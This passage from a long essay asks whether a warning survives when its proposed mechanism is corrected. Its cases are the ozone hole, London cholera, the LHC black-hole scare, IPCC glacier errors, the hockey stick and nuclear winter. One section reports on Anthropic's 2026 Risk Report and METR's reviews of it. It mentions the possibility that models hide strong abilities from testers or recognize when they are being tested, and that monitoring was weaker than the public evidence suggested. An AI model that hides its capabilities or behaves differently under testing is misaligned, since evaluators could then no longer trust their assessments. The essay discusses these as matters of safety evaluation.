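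None of the models in use had predicted this. The 1974 cycle could not explain it either, because the second reaction needs lone oxygen atoms, and there are very few of those in the lower polar stratosphere, where most of the ozone was disappearing. In his Nobel lecture, Rowland (1995) described what chemists worked out instead:

1. During the dark Antarctic winter, winds trap the air over the pole, and it cools to around −80°C. That is cold enough for clouds containing ice and nitric acid to form.
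2. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react and release chlorine gas. The nitric acid they also produce stays in the cloud, so there is little nitrogen dioxide left in the air to lock the chlorine up again.
3. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone as in the first reaction of 1974.
4. Pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules then join together, and sunlight breaks the pairs apart and frees the chlorine. The cycle no longer needs lone oxygen atoms.

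Scientists also considered natural causes. Antarctic springs had become colder, and some thought the cold might be destroying the ozone, but the cooling turned out to follow the loss, because air with less ozone absorbs less sunlight. In 1987 researchers flew an aircraft into the trapped air. On August 23, when the sun had been back for only a few days, they found high levels of chlorine monoxide and almost no ozone loss. On September 16 the chlorine monoxide was still high, and about two-thirds of the ozone had gone. Along the ragged edge of the trapped air, ozone was low wherever chlorine monoxide was high.

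In the same month as that second flight, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which called for a 50% cut in CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990 they changed the cut to a complete phase-out, and in 1992 they moved the major industrial countries' deadline up to the start of 1996.

Molina and Rowland were wrong about where the worst loss would happen, how soon, and through which reactions. But they were right that CFCs carry chlorine into the stratosphere and that chlorine destroys ozone there. The evidence that CFCs carry chlorine that high did not depend on the details of the cycle, since chemists had already found the gases in the air in roughly the amounts that factories had ever produced. The original cycle also seems to work higher up, at 35 to 40 kilometers, where the Academy later concluded that some ozone had already been lost. Someone who holds that a wrong mechanism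 invalidates a warning can fairly say that this mechanism was more incomplete than wrong.

The critics were also somewhat lucky. The reactions missing from the models could have reduced the ozone loss, as chlorine nitrate had done in 1976. In 1984 nobody knew which way the next surprise would go, so nobody had good reason to be confident that the ozone hole, or anything like it, was coming. It was reasonable to conclude that the loss might be much smaller or much larger than 2–4%. Because the gas stays in the air for decades after people stop releasing it, this uncertainty was enough reason to keep worrying.

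### Bad air and the Thames

Cutting CFC production would have helped under either version of the chemistry, because both start with the chlorine in the gases. Some remedies help only if the proposed mechanism is right, as the history of cholera in London shows.

In the 1840s most British doctors and officials believed that cholera came from miasma, foul air that rises from rotting waste. Edwin Chadwick, who led the campaign for cleaner towns, believed this strongly. The reformers were right that filth was dangerous, but people catch cholera by swallowing bacteria from human waste, usually in water. Anyone who had refuted the miasma theory and therefore concluded that London's overflowing cesspools were harmless would have been badly wrong.

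But if the smell is what makes people ill, the urgent task is to get the waste away from their homes. In the late 1840s London's sewer commissioners, Chadwick among them, had the sewers flushed into the Thames, and more and more houses drained into those sewers instead of cesspools. Several companies took drinking water from the same stretch of the river, so the flushing put more sewage into water that people drank. Cholera returned in 1848 and killed about 14,000 Londoners by the end of 1849. The flushing did not bring the disease to the city, which had an epidemic in 1832, and nobody can say how many of the deaths it caused.

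The physician John Snow argued in 1849 that people swallowed whatever caused cholera, and in 1854 he found a way to test this. Two companies supplied water to the same districts of south London, often to neighboring houses, so their customers breathed the same air. The Lambeth company had moved its intake upstream in 1852, away from the city's sewage, but the Southwark and Vauxhall company had not. In the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic, Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth.

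The same theory later helped produce a good remedy. In the summer of 1858 the Thames smelled so bad that Parliament approved a new system of large sewers, which the engineer Joseph Bazalgette designed to carry the waste well downstream of the city. Many of its supporters still thought the smell caused disease. London's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, was worst in a part of the East End that the system did not yet serve.

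In 1848 the reformers could not have been sure how cholera spread, but they could have asked what flushing the sewers would do if it did not spread through air. Discharging the waste downstream of the water intakes helps whether cholera spreads through air or water, whereas discharging it upstream helps only if cholera spreads through air. So someone who accepts a warning still has a strong reason to listen to people who correct its mechanism. If nobody can settle the mechanism in time, the safest remedies are those that would work under every mechanism still plausible.

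### Warnings that people forget

One objection is that people remember the ozone hole and cholera because the danger was real. When a critic's mechanism turns out to be wrong and no harm follows, people usually forget the warning. Famous cases therefore don't show how often a warning turns out to be right despite a wrong mechanism.

Two cases show that a warning can hold up after its proposed mechanism fails, but the objection is right that they don't show how often this happens. To find that out, someone would have to count the false alarms as well, and there have been plenty. You can still judge a particular warning by asking whether there was good evidence for the general feature before the outcome was known. In 1984 there was, because chemists had measured CFCs in the air and knew from the laboratory that chlorine destroys ozone. In the vaccine case, no good evidence remained once the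 gut mechanism had failed and the timing had an ordinary explanation.

Defenders of a failed warning can get around this test by making the feature vaguer. For example, they could say Wakefield had at least noticed that vaccines affect the bodies of small children, which is true, but harmless vaccines and food do too. To support a warning, the feature has to separate dangerous things from safe ones. Carrying chlorine into the stratosphere does this well, since it applies to CFCs but not to the hydrocarbons that replaced them in many spray cans.

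## The view that a correction does not show the technology is safe

People who hold the third view would object to how CFC manufacturers used the falling forecasts of ozone loss even if the ozone hole had never appeared. The lower forecasts gave less reason for fear, but the claim that the gases were safe needed its own evidence.

Suppose a passenger refuses to board a small plane because she thinks its wings are too short. The pilot correctly explains that this model flies well with short wings. She now has an answer about the wings, but she still doesn't know whether the engine is safe. She could learn more from the maintenance log, but the airline keeps it and she has never seen it. People who hold this view usually want the airline to produce the log, because it has the records and chose to sell the flight.

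She could also reasonably board without seeing the log, since nearly all flights land safely. The view is stronger for new technologies, or when the possible harm is so large that nobody could learn from the first accident.

### Two replies to the black-hole warning

In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. According to some theories in which space has extra, hidden dimensions, the collisions could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds, through a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted. Otto Rössler, a German biochemist known for his work on chaos theory, argued that it would not evaporate and might settle inside the Earth and swallow the planet.

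Rössler's case depended on a new definition of distance near a black hole, which put its edge infinitely far away, so that no radiation could escape. Hermann Nicolai, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, replied that whether a black hole radiates cannot depend on the coordinates used to describe it. He added that Rössler partly relied on a theory of gravity that had been untenable since 1915, because among other failures it predicts that gravity does not bend light. He also found a contradiction in the argument, since by Rössler's own account the infinite distance meant that a black hole could not form in a finite time, in which case the collider could never make one.

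*Der LHC ist sicher* ("The LHC is safe"), a 2008 press release from KET, the committee that represents Germany's particle physicists, directed readers to remarks on gravity by Nicolai and another physicist, Domenico Giulini. It separately listed a long paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which served a different purpose.

Nicolai's reply undercut the warning by removing Rössler's reason for thinking that black holes would last. Anyone who read only that reply would go back to trusting Hawking's prediction that black holes evaporate, which has strong theoretical support, although nobody has observed it happening. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) conceded that Hawking's original derivation used apparently invalid assumptions, though physicists have since reached the same result in other ways. They then assumed,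 for the sake of argument, that black holes do not evaporate.

The Earth's survival under cosmic rays doesn't settle whether the collider is safe. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth for billions of years at energies well above the collider's, so their collisions have already produced anything the collider can. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the planet, whereas one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay.

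A charged black hole would lose energy to the matter around it and stop inside the Earth if it were light enough, or inside the Sun if it were heavier. The Earth and Sun still exist, so charged black holes must be harmless. A neutral black hole could pass through both, though. Giddings and Mangano doubted that a black hole could lose its charge without also evaporating, because both processes follow from similar quantum principles, but they also assumed, for the sake of argument, that it could.

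They then turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the collapsed remains of stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions make gravity stronger than usual. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometers, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to harm the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometers, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars known to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap and together cover every possible distance. They made the assumptions least favorable to their conclusion, using the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside the stars.

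Giddings and Mangano rebutted the warning by giving reasons to think the Earth is safe even if Rössler was right that black holes never evaporate.

Rössler answered in a post for the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with technological dangers. He argued that a neutron star's core is a frictionless fluid in which a black hole would stop growing, so the survival of neutron stars does not guarantee safety. This objection does not apply to white dwarfs. Another physicist proposed black holes that last for a while, take in matter quickly and give off harmful radiation, without leaving a trace astronomers could have noticed. In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano called this scenario inconsistent. The collider produced its first collisions in 2009, and physicists have found no black holes in its data.

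### The chance that an argument is flawed

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Such a number is hard to trust because the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is enormously larger.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. Then

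P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. A safety study estimates only P(X|A).

Suppose a study estimates the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. You think there is a 1% chance that the study contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of the disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, to your estimate. The possibility that the study is sound adds only about one in a billion, so your estimate should be about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the study's figure. Looking for mistakes in the study would then improve your estimate far more than refining its calculation.

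The same formula applies to warnings. Suppose a critic's argument implies a 50% chance of disaster, and a corrector persuades you that the argument is 95% likely to be flawed. If it is flawed, you would put the chance of disaster at 1%. Your overall estimate is then about 3.5%, with 2.5% coming from the 5% chance that the argument is sound and 0.95% from the 95% chance that it is flawed. That is far below 50%, but few people would call a technology safe if it had a 3.5% chance of causing a disaster.

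If you would put the risk at 1% without the critic's argument, then even certainty that the argument was flawed would lower your estimate only to 1%. To go lower, you would need evidence about the technology itself.

Ord and colleagues take part of their evidence that safety arguments contain flaws from an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. An influential analysis put the chance of one kind of disaster there below two in a billion per year. The analysis had around 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, there would be about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the analysis, far larger than the risk it was meant to measure.

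The wider safety case for that collider did contain a flaw, and the machine ran for five years before anyone noticed it. The case relied partly on the fact that planets and stars have survived a vast number of similar natural collisions. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, corrected for it, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The flaw did not change the conclusion that the collider was safe, but nobody could have known that before checking.

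Other mistakes have had worse results. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They were experts with strong reasons to get the number right, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the test yielded 15 megatons. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

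Wimsatt's point that independent arguments rarely all fail together applies to safety arguments too. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments: black holes evaporate, they could not shed their charge without evaporating, and dense stars have survived. The arguments about evaporation and charge depend on similar quantum principles, so a mistake in those principles could defeat both, much as shared assumptions skewed the 12 models of group selection. The argument from the stars depends mostly on astronomy, so it adds the most independent support.

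The hardest number to estimate in the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of a disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues illustrated this with the LHC. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability has to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Suppose the safety report had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and wanted more analysis before anyone relied on the report alone.

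A physicist could answer that 0.15% is absurdly high for a disaster that nobody has reason to expect. The formula can't settle that disagreement, because nobody can measure how likely a disaster is if physicists have made some unknown mistake. Anyone applying the formula to AI has the same problem. Someone who initially puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at 10% can agree that a particular warning has failed and still disagree widely about the danger.

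### Who should supply the evidence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon examined what they took to be the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity and concluded that it is invalid because its premises use "intelligence" in different senses. One premise is that AI will become far more intelligent than people. Another, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. They argued that the first is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the second is plausible only for skill at finding means to an end.

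Müller and Cannon declined a request to argue that AI poses no such risk. Finding a gap between two premises gave them no grounds for that claim, which would require evidence about what AI systems can do and how people will build and control them. Holders of the third view think Müller and Cannon behaved as correctors should. On this view, a corrector who claims only that an argument fails doesn't have to prove safety. That duty falls on the people who build the systems, because they expose others to the risk and have most of the relevant data.

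AI companies have begun to publish safety cases, and outsiders have begun to examine them. One is the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and covers three dangers: misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend; the use of AI to automate research; and help with chemical and biological weapons.

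Anthropic makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers and that the expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low. It also claims that its analysis of how things could go wrong is sufficient. The proposal about short-lived black holes challenged the same kind of claim about the collider, since a safety argument covers only the dangers people thought of when making it. Anthropic lists some weaknesses itself, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

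Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this part for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

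The reviewers undermined much of a safety argument but agreed with its conclusion for a different reason. Their criticism does not show that the models were dangerous, just as Nicolai's criticism of Rössler does not show that the collider was safe. However, the reviewers' reason will stop applying as models become more capable.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was also limited. They describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

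METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had much more access to private data when it reviewed the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

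The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's latest conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. So Anthropic did have the best evidence, as the third view assumes, but it also had a commercial reason to keep that evidence private.

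Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an earlier AI incident, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she asks companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators.

### What a duty to prove safety would cost

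Nobody could use any technology if its builder first had to prove it safe, because no trial can rule out a harm that appears after fifty years or affects one person in ten million. The International Agency for Research on Cancer used to have a category for substances that are probably not carcinogenic to humans, which required strong evidence of no effect. By 2013, the agency had put only one substance in that category.

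The legal scholar Cass Sunstein develops this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He criticizes the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it is real. He argues that a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including regulation, because every option carries risks. If a regulator holds back a new drug until its maker proves it safe, people avoid its side effects, but some patients may die of a disease it would have treated. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of these risks and overlook others. He accepts a narrower rule for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, under which regulators give special weight to the worst case but must still consider the cost of preventing it.

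Warnings are also easier to make than to answer. Someone can invent one in an afternoon, while Giddings and Mangano needed about 90 pages to address the warning about black holes. If every warning had to be answered at that length, a few determined people could stop any project.

Ord and colleagues consider a version of this objection. You can't completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so their reasoning might seem to forbid dropping pencils. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works well for pencils but less well for an invented warning with a detailed story, because the story can make harm seem more likely than it is.

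People who worry about false alarms often say that precaution leads governments to restrict many harmless things. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (European Environment Agency, 2013), Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that others had called false alarms. They agreed that four were: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures concerning saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of corn. In about a third of the cases, they found that the risk was real. Acid rain, for example, had been dismissed by some writers but damaged sensitive forests. In another third, including mobile phones, they judged the evidence still too uncertain. They thought people who called those alarms false had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

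Their strict definition required that regulators had acted on the suspected risk and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose it. The MMR scare does not count, because it led to no regulation.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier publication of the study for labeling many uncertain risks as real. For example, the researchers treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causal. Such criteria could hide false alarms, which might explain why the researchers found so few.

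Even if all the labels were right, four out of 88 would not be the rate at which warnings turn out to be false, because the list began with complaints about regulation and the definition excluded every false warning that regulators had ignored. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, which is more than their count can support. They did show that many well-known examples of overreaction are poor examples. They also acknowledge that the measures against swine flu, a false alarm, caused some deaths and took resources away from other health risks.

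Builders can owe the public evidence of safety without having to answer every warning. Giddings and Mangano wrote their 90 pages because some physicists had suggested that black holes might not all evaporate, which left a gap in the usual safety argument whether or not Rössler's redefinition of distance made sense. A builder can reasonably be expected to close gaps like that one. The size of the possible harm matters too. Ord and colleagues think an additional one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves further study, while the same additional chance of a house fire does not.

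## How to tell whether a mistake carries the conclusion

Everyone in this debate accepts that an error invalidates a warning only if the warning depends on it, but they disagree about which errors those are. Critics tend to call their own mistakes details, while the people correcting them tend to think those mistakes are important. Three checks can settle some of these disputes without trusting either side. You can remove the mistaken claim and see whether anything depended on it. You can correct the claim and redo the argument. And you can ask whether the new answer is different enough to change what anyone should do.

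### Separate routes and linked premises in numbers

Suppose a critic describes two independent ways a technology could cause a disaster, one with a 10% chance and the other with an 8% chance. The chance that neither happens is 0.90 × 0.92, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is about 17%. If someone shows that the first is impossible, the estimate drops to 8%.

Another critic describes one way the harm could happen, which requires three things to be true. The first has a probability of 0.5. The second has a probability of 0.4 if the first is true, and the third has a probability of 0.5 if the first two are true. The critic's estimate is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. A corrector then shows that the probability of the first is only 0.2, which lowers the estimate to 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 4%.

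A government that would act on a 5% chance of this disaster should still act in the first case but no longer in the second, even though the first correction refuted a whole mechanism and the second only made one step less likely. So you can't reliably judge how much of a warning still holds by how badly the critic seems to have lost the exchange.

Routes that look separate can also depend on the same assumption. Suppose both of the first critic's routes require a new kind of machine, which has a 50% chance of ever existing, and that if it exists the routes have chances of 20% and 16%. Their overall chances are still 10% and 8%, and together they give about 16%. But if a correction cuts the machine's chance of existing to 10%, the total falls to about 3%. The critic would be wrong to fall back on the second route, because the correction weakens both.

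Few real warnings come with numbers like these, which is why the checks below mostly work on the structure of the argument.

### Deleting the claim: the glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, wrote in its report's chapter on Asia that the Himalayan glaciers had a very high likelihood of disappearing by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) pointed out in a letter to *Science* that this would require the glaciers to lose ice 25 times as fast from 1999 to 2035 as they had from 1960 to 1999. The glaciologist Georg Kaser said the highest of them would melt only with 18°C of warming, according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010).

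The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine story about an unpublished study. That study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The next sentence in the chapter predicted that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometers by 2035. That prediction seems to come from a rough estimate for all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the year as 2350. Yale Climate Connections (2010) observed that a careful reader could have spotted trouble without checking the sources, because one sentence had all the ice gone by 2035 and the next had a fifth of it left. The starting area was also about 15 times too large.

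RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, argued that fixing the error meant deleting two sentences on page 493. The error had not affected the IPCC's proper projections for glaciers, which were in a different volume that glacier experts had helped to write.

After the Dutch parliament asked for a check, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency traced the 32 statements about regional impacts in the IPCC's top-level summary back through the chapters to the underlying research. It reported the results in *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010). Part of the glacier claim had reached a box in a technical summary, but none of the 32 statements used it, so deleting it changed none of them. The agency was not wholly neutral, since its staff had contributed to IPCC reports and had supplied another of the errors in this one, that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct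 figure is 26%. The Dutch academy of sciences supervised the review.

This kind of check works only if you know what a conclusion is based on. Seven of the 32 statements contained information that the agency's analysts could not adequately trace to the chapters or the literature, so you can't tell how deleting something would affect them. One of the seven predicted that fresh water would become scarcer across much of Asia by the 2050s, but model results elsewhere in the same IPCC report showed annual river flow increasing in the south, east and southeast of the continent.

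Whether the mistaken 2035 date undermines a conclusion depends on which conclusion it is. AFP's *UN climate panel admits Himalaya glacier data poorly substantiated* (2010) reported Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, as saying that one wrong number took nothing away from the evidence on climate change. He was right about climate change in general. Some politicians had wanted to reconsider Dutch flood defenses, but the error didn't weaken the case for those either, because the Himalayan glaciers contribute only about 2% of the current rise in sea level.

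But Pachauri's answer did not help an Indian official who had been planning for dry rivers in 2035, because the date was the part of the warning that official relied on. The IPCC (2010) defended its broader statement that shrinking glaciers and snow would reduce water supplies in regions where a sixth of the world's people live, and called it "robust". The Dutch analysts gave less weight to the Himalayan part. They estimated that melting glaciers provide only one to a few percent of the water supply of the half a billion people downstream, although tens of millions in drier places such as parts of Pakistan and western China depend on them much more. The ice itself is still in danger. One recent estimate is that two-thirds of it will be lost by 2100 if governments miss their climate targets, according to The Conversation's *Two thirds of glacier ice in the Himalayas will be lost*.

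### Repairing the claim: the hockey stick

Deletion is too crude a test when the conclusion depends on the mistaken calculation. The Dutch analysts also found a mistake of this kind, in the IPCC's projection that climate change would expose between 75 and 250 million more Africans to water stress by 2020. The IPCC had added up the extremes for each part of Africa, which doesn't give valid extremes for the whole continent. When the original researcher redid the sum, the range became 90 to 220 million, and the warning was about as serious as before.

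A far more bitter dispute of this kind concerned the "hockey stick". In 1998 the climate scientists Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published an estimate of the Northern Hemisphere's temperature back to 1400, using tree rings, ice cores and other natural records. In 1999 they extended it to the year 1000. The curve was roughly flat for centuries, like the shaft of a hockey stick, then rose steeply in the twentieth century, like the blade.

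Some regions had dozens of tree-ring records, so Mann's team condensed them using principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a data set. The first step is normally to subtract from each record its average over the whole period. The team instead subtracted the average for 1902–1980, which exaggerated any record whose twentieth century was unusual.

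A record that stays at 0 for 520 years and then at 1 for the last 80 has an average of about 0.13, and the squared distances from that average add up to about 69. If you instead subtract the average of the last 80 years, which is 1, the first 520 years are each one unit away, and the squared distances add up to 520. The method then treats the record as having seven and a half times its real variation, so its shape is likely to dominate the leading pattern.

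In 2005 Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in the mining industry, and the economist Ross McKitrick tested the method on random series that contained no information about climate. The leading pattern nearly always looked like a hockey stick. In Pollock's terms this undercut the curve, since the method would have produced a blade in the leading pattern whether or not the trees had recorded one.

When other researchers corrected the average, the hockey-stick pattern in the North American trees fell from first place to fourth. If you keep only the two leading patterns, as Mann's team had done for the earliest trees in that group, you lose the hockey stick and the fifteenth century comes out much warmer. If you keep five, as a standard rule for choosing the number recommends, the hockey stick is included. Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann reran the whole reconstruction this way and found that the early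 fifteenth century became only 0.05 to 0.10°C warmer. They also found that the curve for that century depended heavily on a group of pines in the western United States. Without the pines, the reconstruction poorly matched early thermometer readings held back as a test.

In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council agreed that the averaging was a mistake, but found that it made little difference to the curve, since reconstructions that skipped principal component analysis looked much the same. It recommended avoiding trees like those pines. The committee had high confidence that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years, and less confidence about the period from 900 to 1600. It thought the last few decades were plausibly the warmest of the millennium, but had little confidence in the claim in the 1999 paper that the 1990s were the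 warmest decade and 1998 the warmest year. Later reconstructions mostly supported the shape of the curve. Mann and a larger group dropped the faulty step in 2008 and found recent warmth unusual over at least 1,300 years, even without tree rings. In 2019 an international consortium applied seven statistical methods to a shared set of records and found that the fastest warming of the past 2,000 years came in the second half of the twentieth century.

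The shape of the curve did not depend on the averaging error. The claim about 1998 was weakened, mostly because the evidence for medieval temperatures was thin. The committee pointed out that these reconstructions were never the main evidence for the wider warning about greenhouse gases.

Edward Wegman, a statistician who led a separate review for a congressional committee, objected that a correct answer from a wrong method is still bad science. That is a fair criticism of the 1998 paper, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the answer was correct, and Wegman's team did not rerun the reconstruction with the mistake fixed. Even a rerun may not settle the question. McIntyre and McKitrick had fixed the same mistake and got a different curve, because the fix required them to choose how many patterns to keep. When a fix leaves a choice like that, a reader has to compare the results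 under each option and then judge which option is better justified.

### Asking whether the new size changes the decision: nuclear winter

Sometimes correcting a mistake clearly changes the answer, but it can still be unclear whether the change is large enough to matter. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan warned that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war would block the sun. In their main case, a war with 5,000 megatons of explosives, the average temperature on land fell from about 13°C to −23°C within weeks. They thought that as little as 100 megatons dropped on cities could bring freezing temperatures even in summer.

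Their one-dimensional model followed a single column of air up from a dry surface, so it had no oceans, winds or seasons, and it spread the smoke evenly. The team estimated that heat from the sea might reduce the cooling by about 30% in the middle of continents and 70% near coasts, which would have cut an inland drop of 36°C to about 25°C.

The full correction was larger. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported results from a three-dimensional model with oceans and winds, in which rain also washed out some of the smoke. For a war in July, the average cooling over land in the northern middle latitudes was about 12°C, a third of the original figure. They compared the result to autumn and thought the most apocalyptic version of the warning, that humans might not survive, had become very improbable.

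If farmland that normally averages 20°C in July averages 8°C instead, most crops will not ripen. A 1985 international scientific study concluded that a large nuclear war might put more people at risk from starvation than from the explosions, and a 12°C drop in summer is easily enough for that. The correction therefore mattered little to a government deciding whether a nuclear war would be a disaster, or to a country far from the fighting deciding whether to store food.

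The threshold did matter to one policy argument. Sagan had argued that because the climate effects set in at a fairly low threshold, the superpowers should cut their arsenals below it, to somewhere between about 500 and 2,000 warheads. Once the correction removed the sharp threshold, his argument for those numbers failed, and anyone who wanted small arsenals needed other reasons. A reader who asked only whether nuclear winter was real would have missed that the correction defeated this argument but barely affected another.

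The estimate has since changed again. In 2007 Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a modern climate model with 150 million tons of smoke, roughly what they expected from a war with the American and Russian arsenals. The planet's average temperature was 7 to 8°C lower for several years and still 4°C lower after a decade. Unlike the earlier figures, this average includes the oceans, which cool slowly. Large parts of North America cooled by more than 20°C. The 1980s models had mostly covered weeks or months and had little or no upper atmosphere. In the newer model, sunlight heats the smoke, which rises above the rain and stays up for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after such a war.

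The climate effects of smaller wars are more disputed. In 2018, Jon Reisner and others at the Los Alamos laboratory simulated an exchange of 100 small weapons between India and Pakistan and found that far too little soot got high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others replied that the simulated target had much less to burn than a dense city. If the Los Alamos team is right, the correction could overturn a warning about that war, since the cooling might be so slight that farmers would hardly notice it. The same correction would not automatically apply to a war that produced 150 million tons of soot.

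### Harmless falsehoods and falsehoods with limits

Sagan's team knew their model was false in several ways before anyone corrected it, as is true of most scientific models. In 1981 the philosopher Alan Musgrave distinguished three things people can mean when they make a false assumption. Suppose an economist writes "assume the government has a balanced budget". This may be a negligibility assumption, meaning that the budget is not balanced but the difference is too small to affect the result. It may be a domain assumption, meaning that the theory applies only to countries with balanced budgets. Or it may be a heuristic assumption, which the economist makes as a first step and intends to remove later.

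A critic's false assumption matters a lot if the warning applies only where the assumption holds, but not if its effect on the conclusion is negligible. For example, ignoring air resistance is harmless if you are warning someone about a falling brick, but a serious mistake if the object is a feather.

Musgrave also noticed that a theorist may start with one kind of assumption and switch to another when challenged. The economist first says that the budget makes no difference, and when someone shows that it does, replies that the theory was only about balanced budgets. The second claim is acceptable but narrower, so a critic who makes the same move should say that the warning now covers fewer cases.

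### Which parts of a failed theory did the work

Philosophers of science have long debated a version of this problem. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists now reject, and argued that success is therefore weak evidence of truth. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos replied in the 1990s that scientists had usually kept the parts of those theories responsible for their successes and rejected parts that had not contributed.

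Kitcher's main example is Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. Fresnel believed that light was a vibration in the ether, a substance filling all of space. In 1818 his theory turned out to imply a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc, which seemed absurd until François Arago looked and found it. There is no ether, but the prediction comes from adding up waves that arrive by different paths, and the sum is the same whatever is waving. Kitcher calls the parts of a theory that produce such predictions working posits, and things like the ether presuppositional posits. Psillos makes a similar case about heat, which many scientists of that time took to be a fluid called caloric. He argues that the successful laws about heat did not require the fluid, and that the scientists involved were often cautious about it.

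P. Kyle Stanford objects that this is too easy in hindsight. We decide which parts of an old theory were true by checking them against present science, then credit those same parts with the theory's successes, so the parts we credit are bound to be the ones we kept. The scientists themselves often couldn't tell which parts their successes depended on. James Clerk Maxwell, who gave us the modern theory of light, thought that waves without a medium made no sense.

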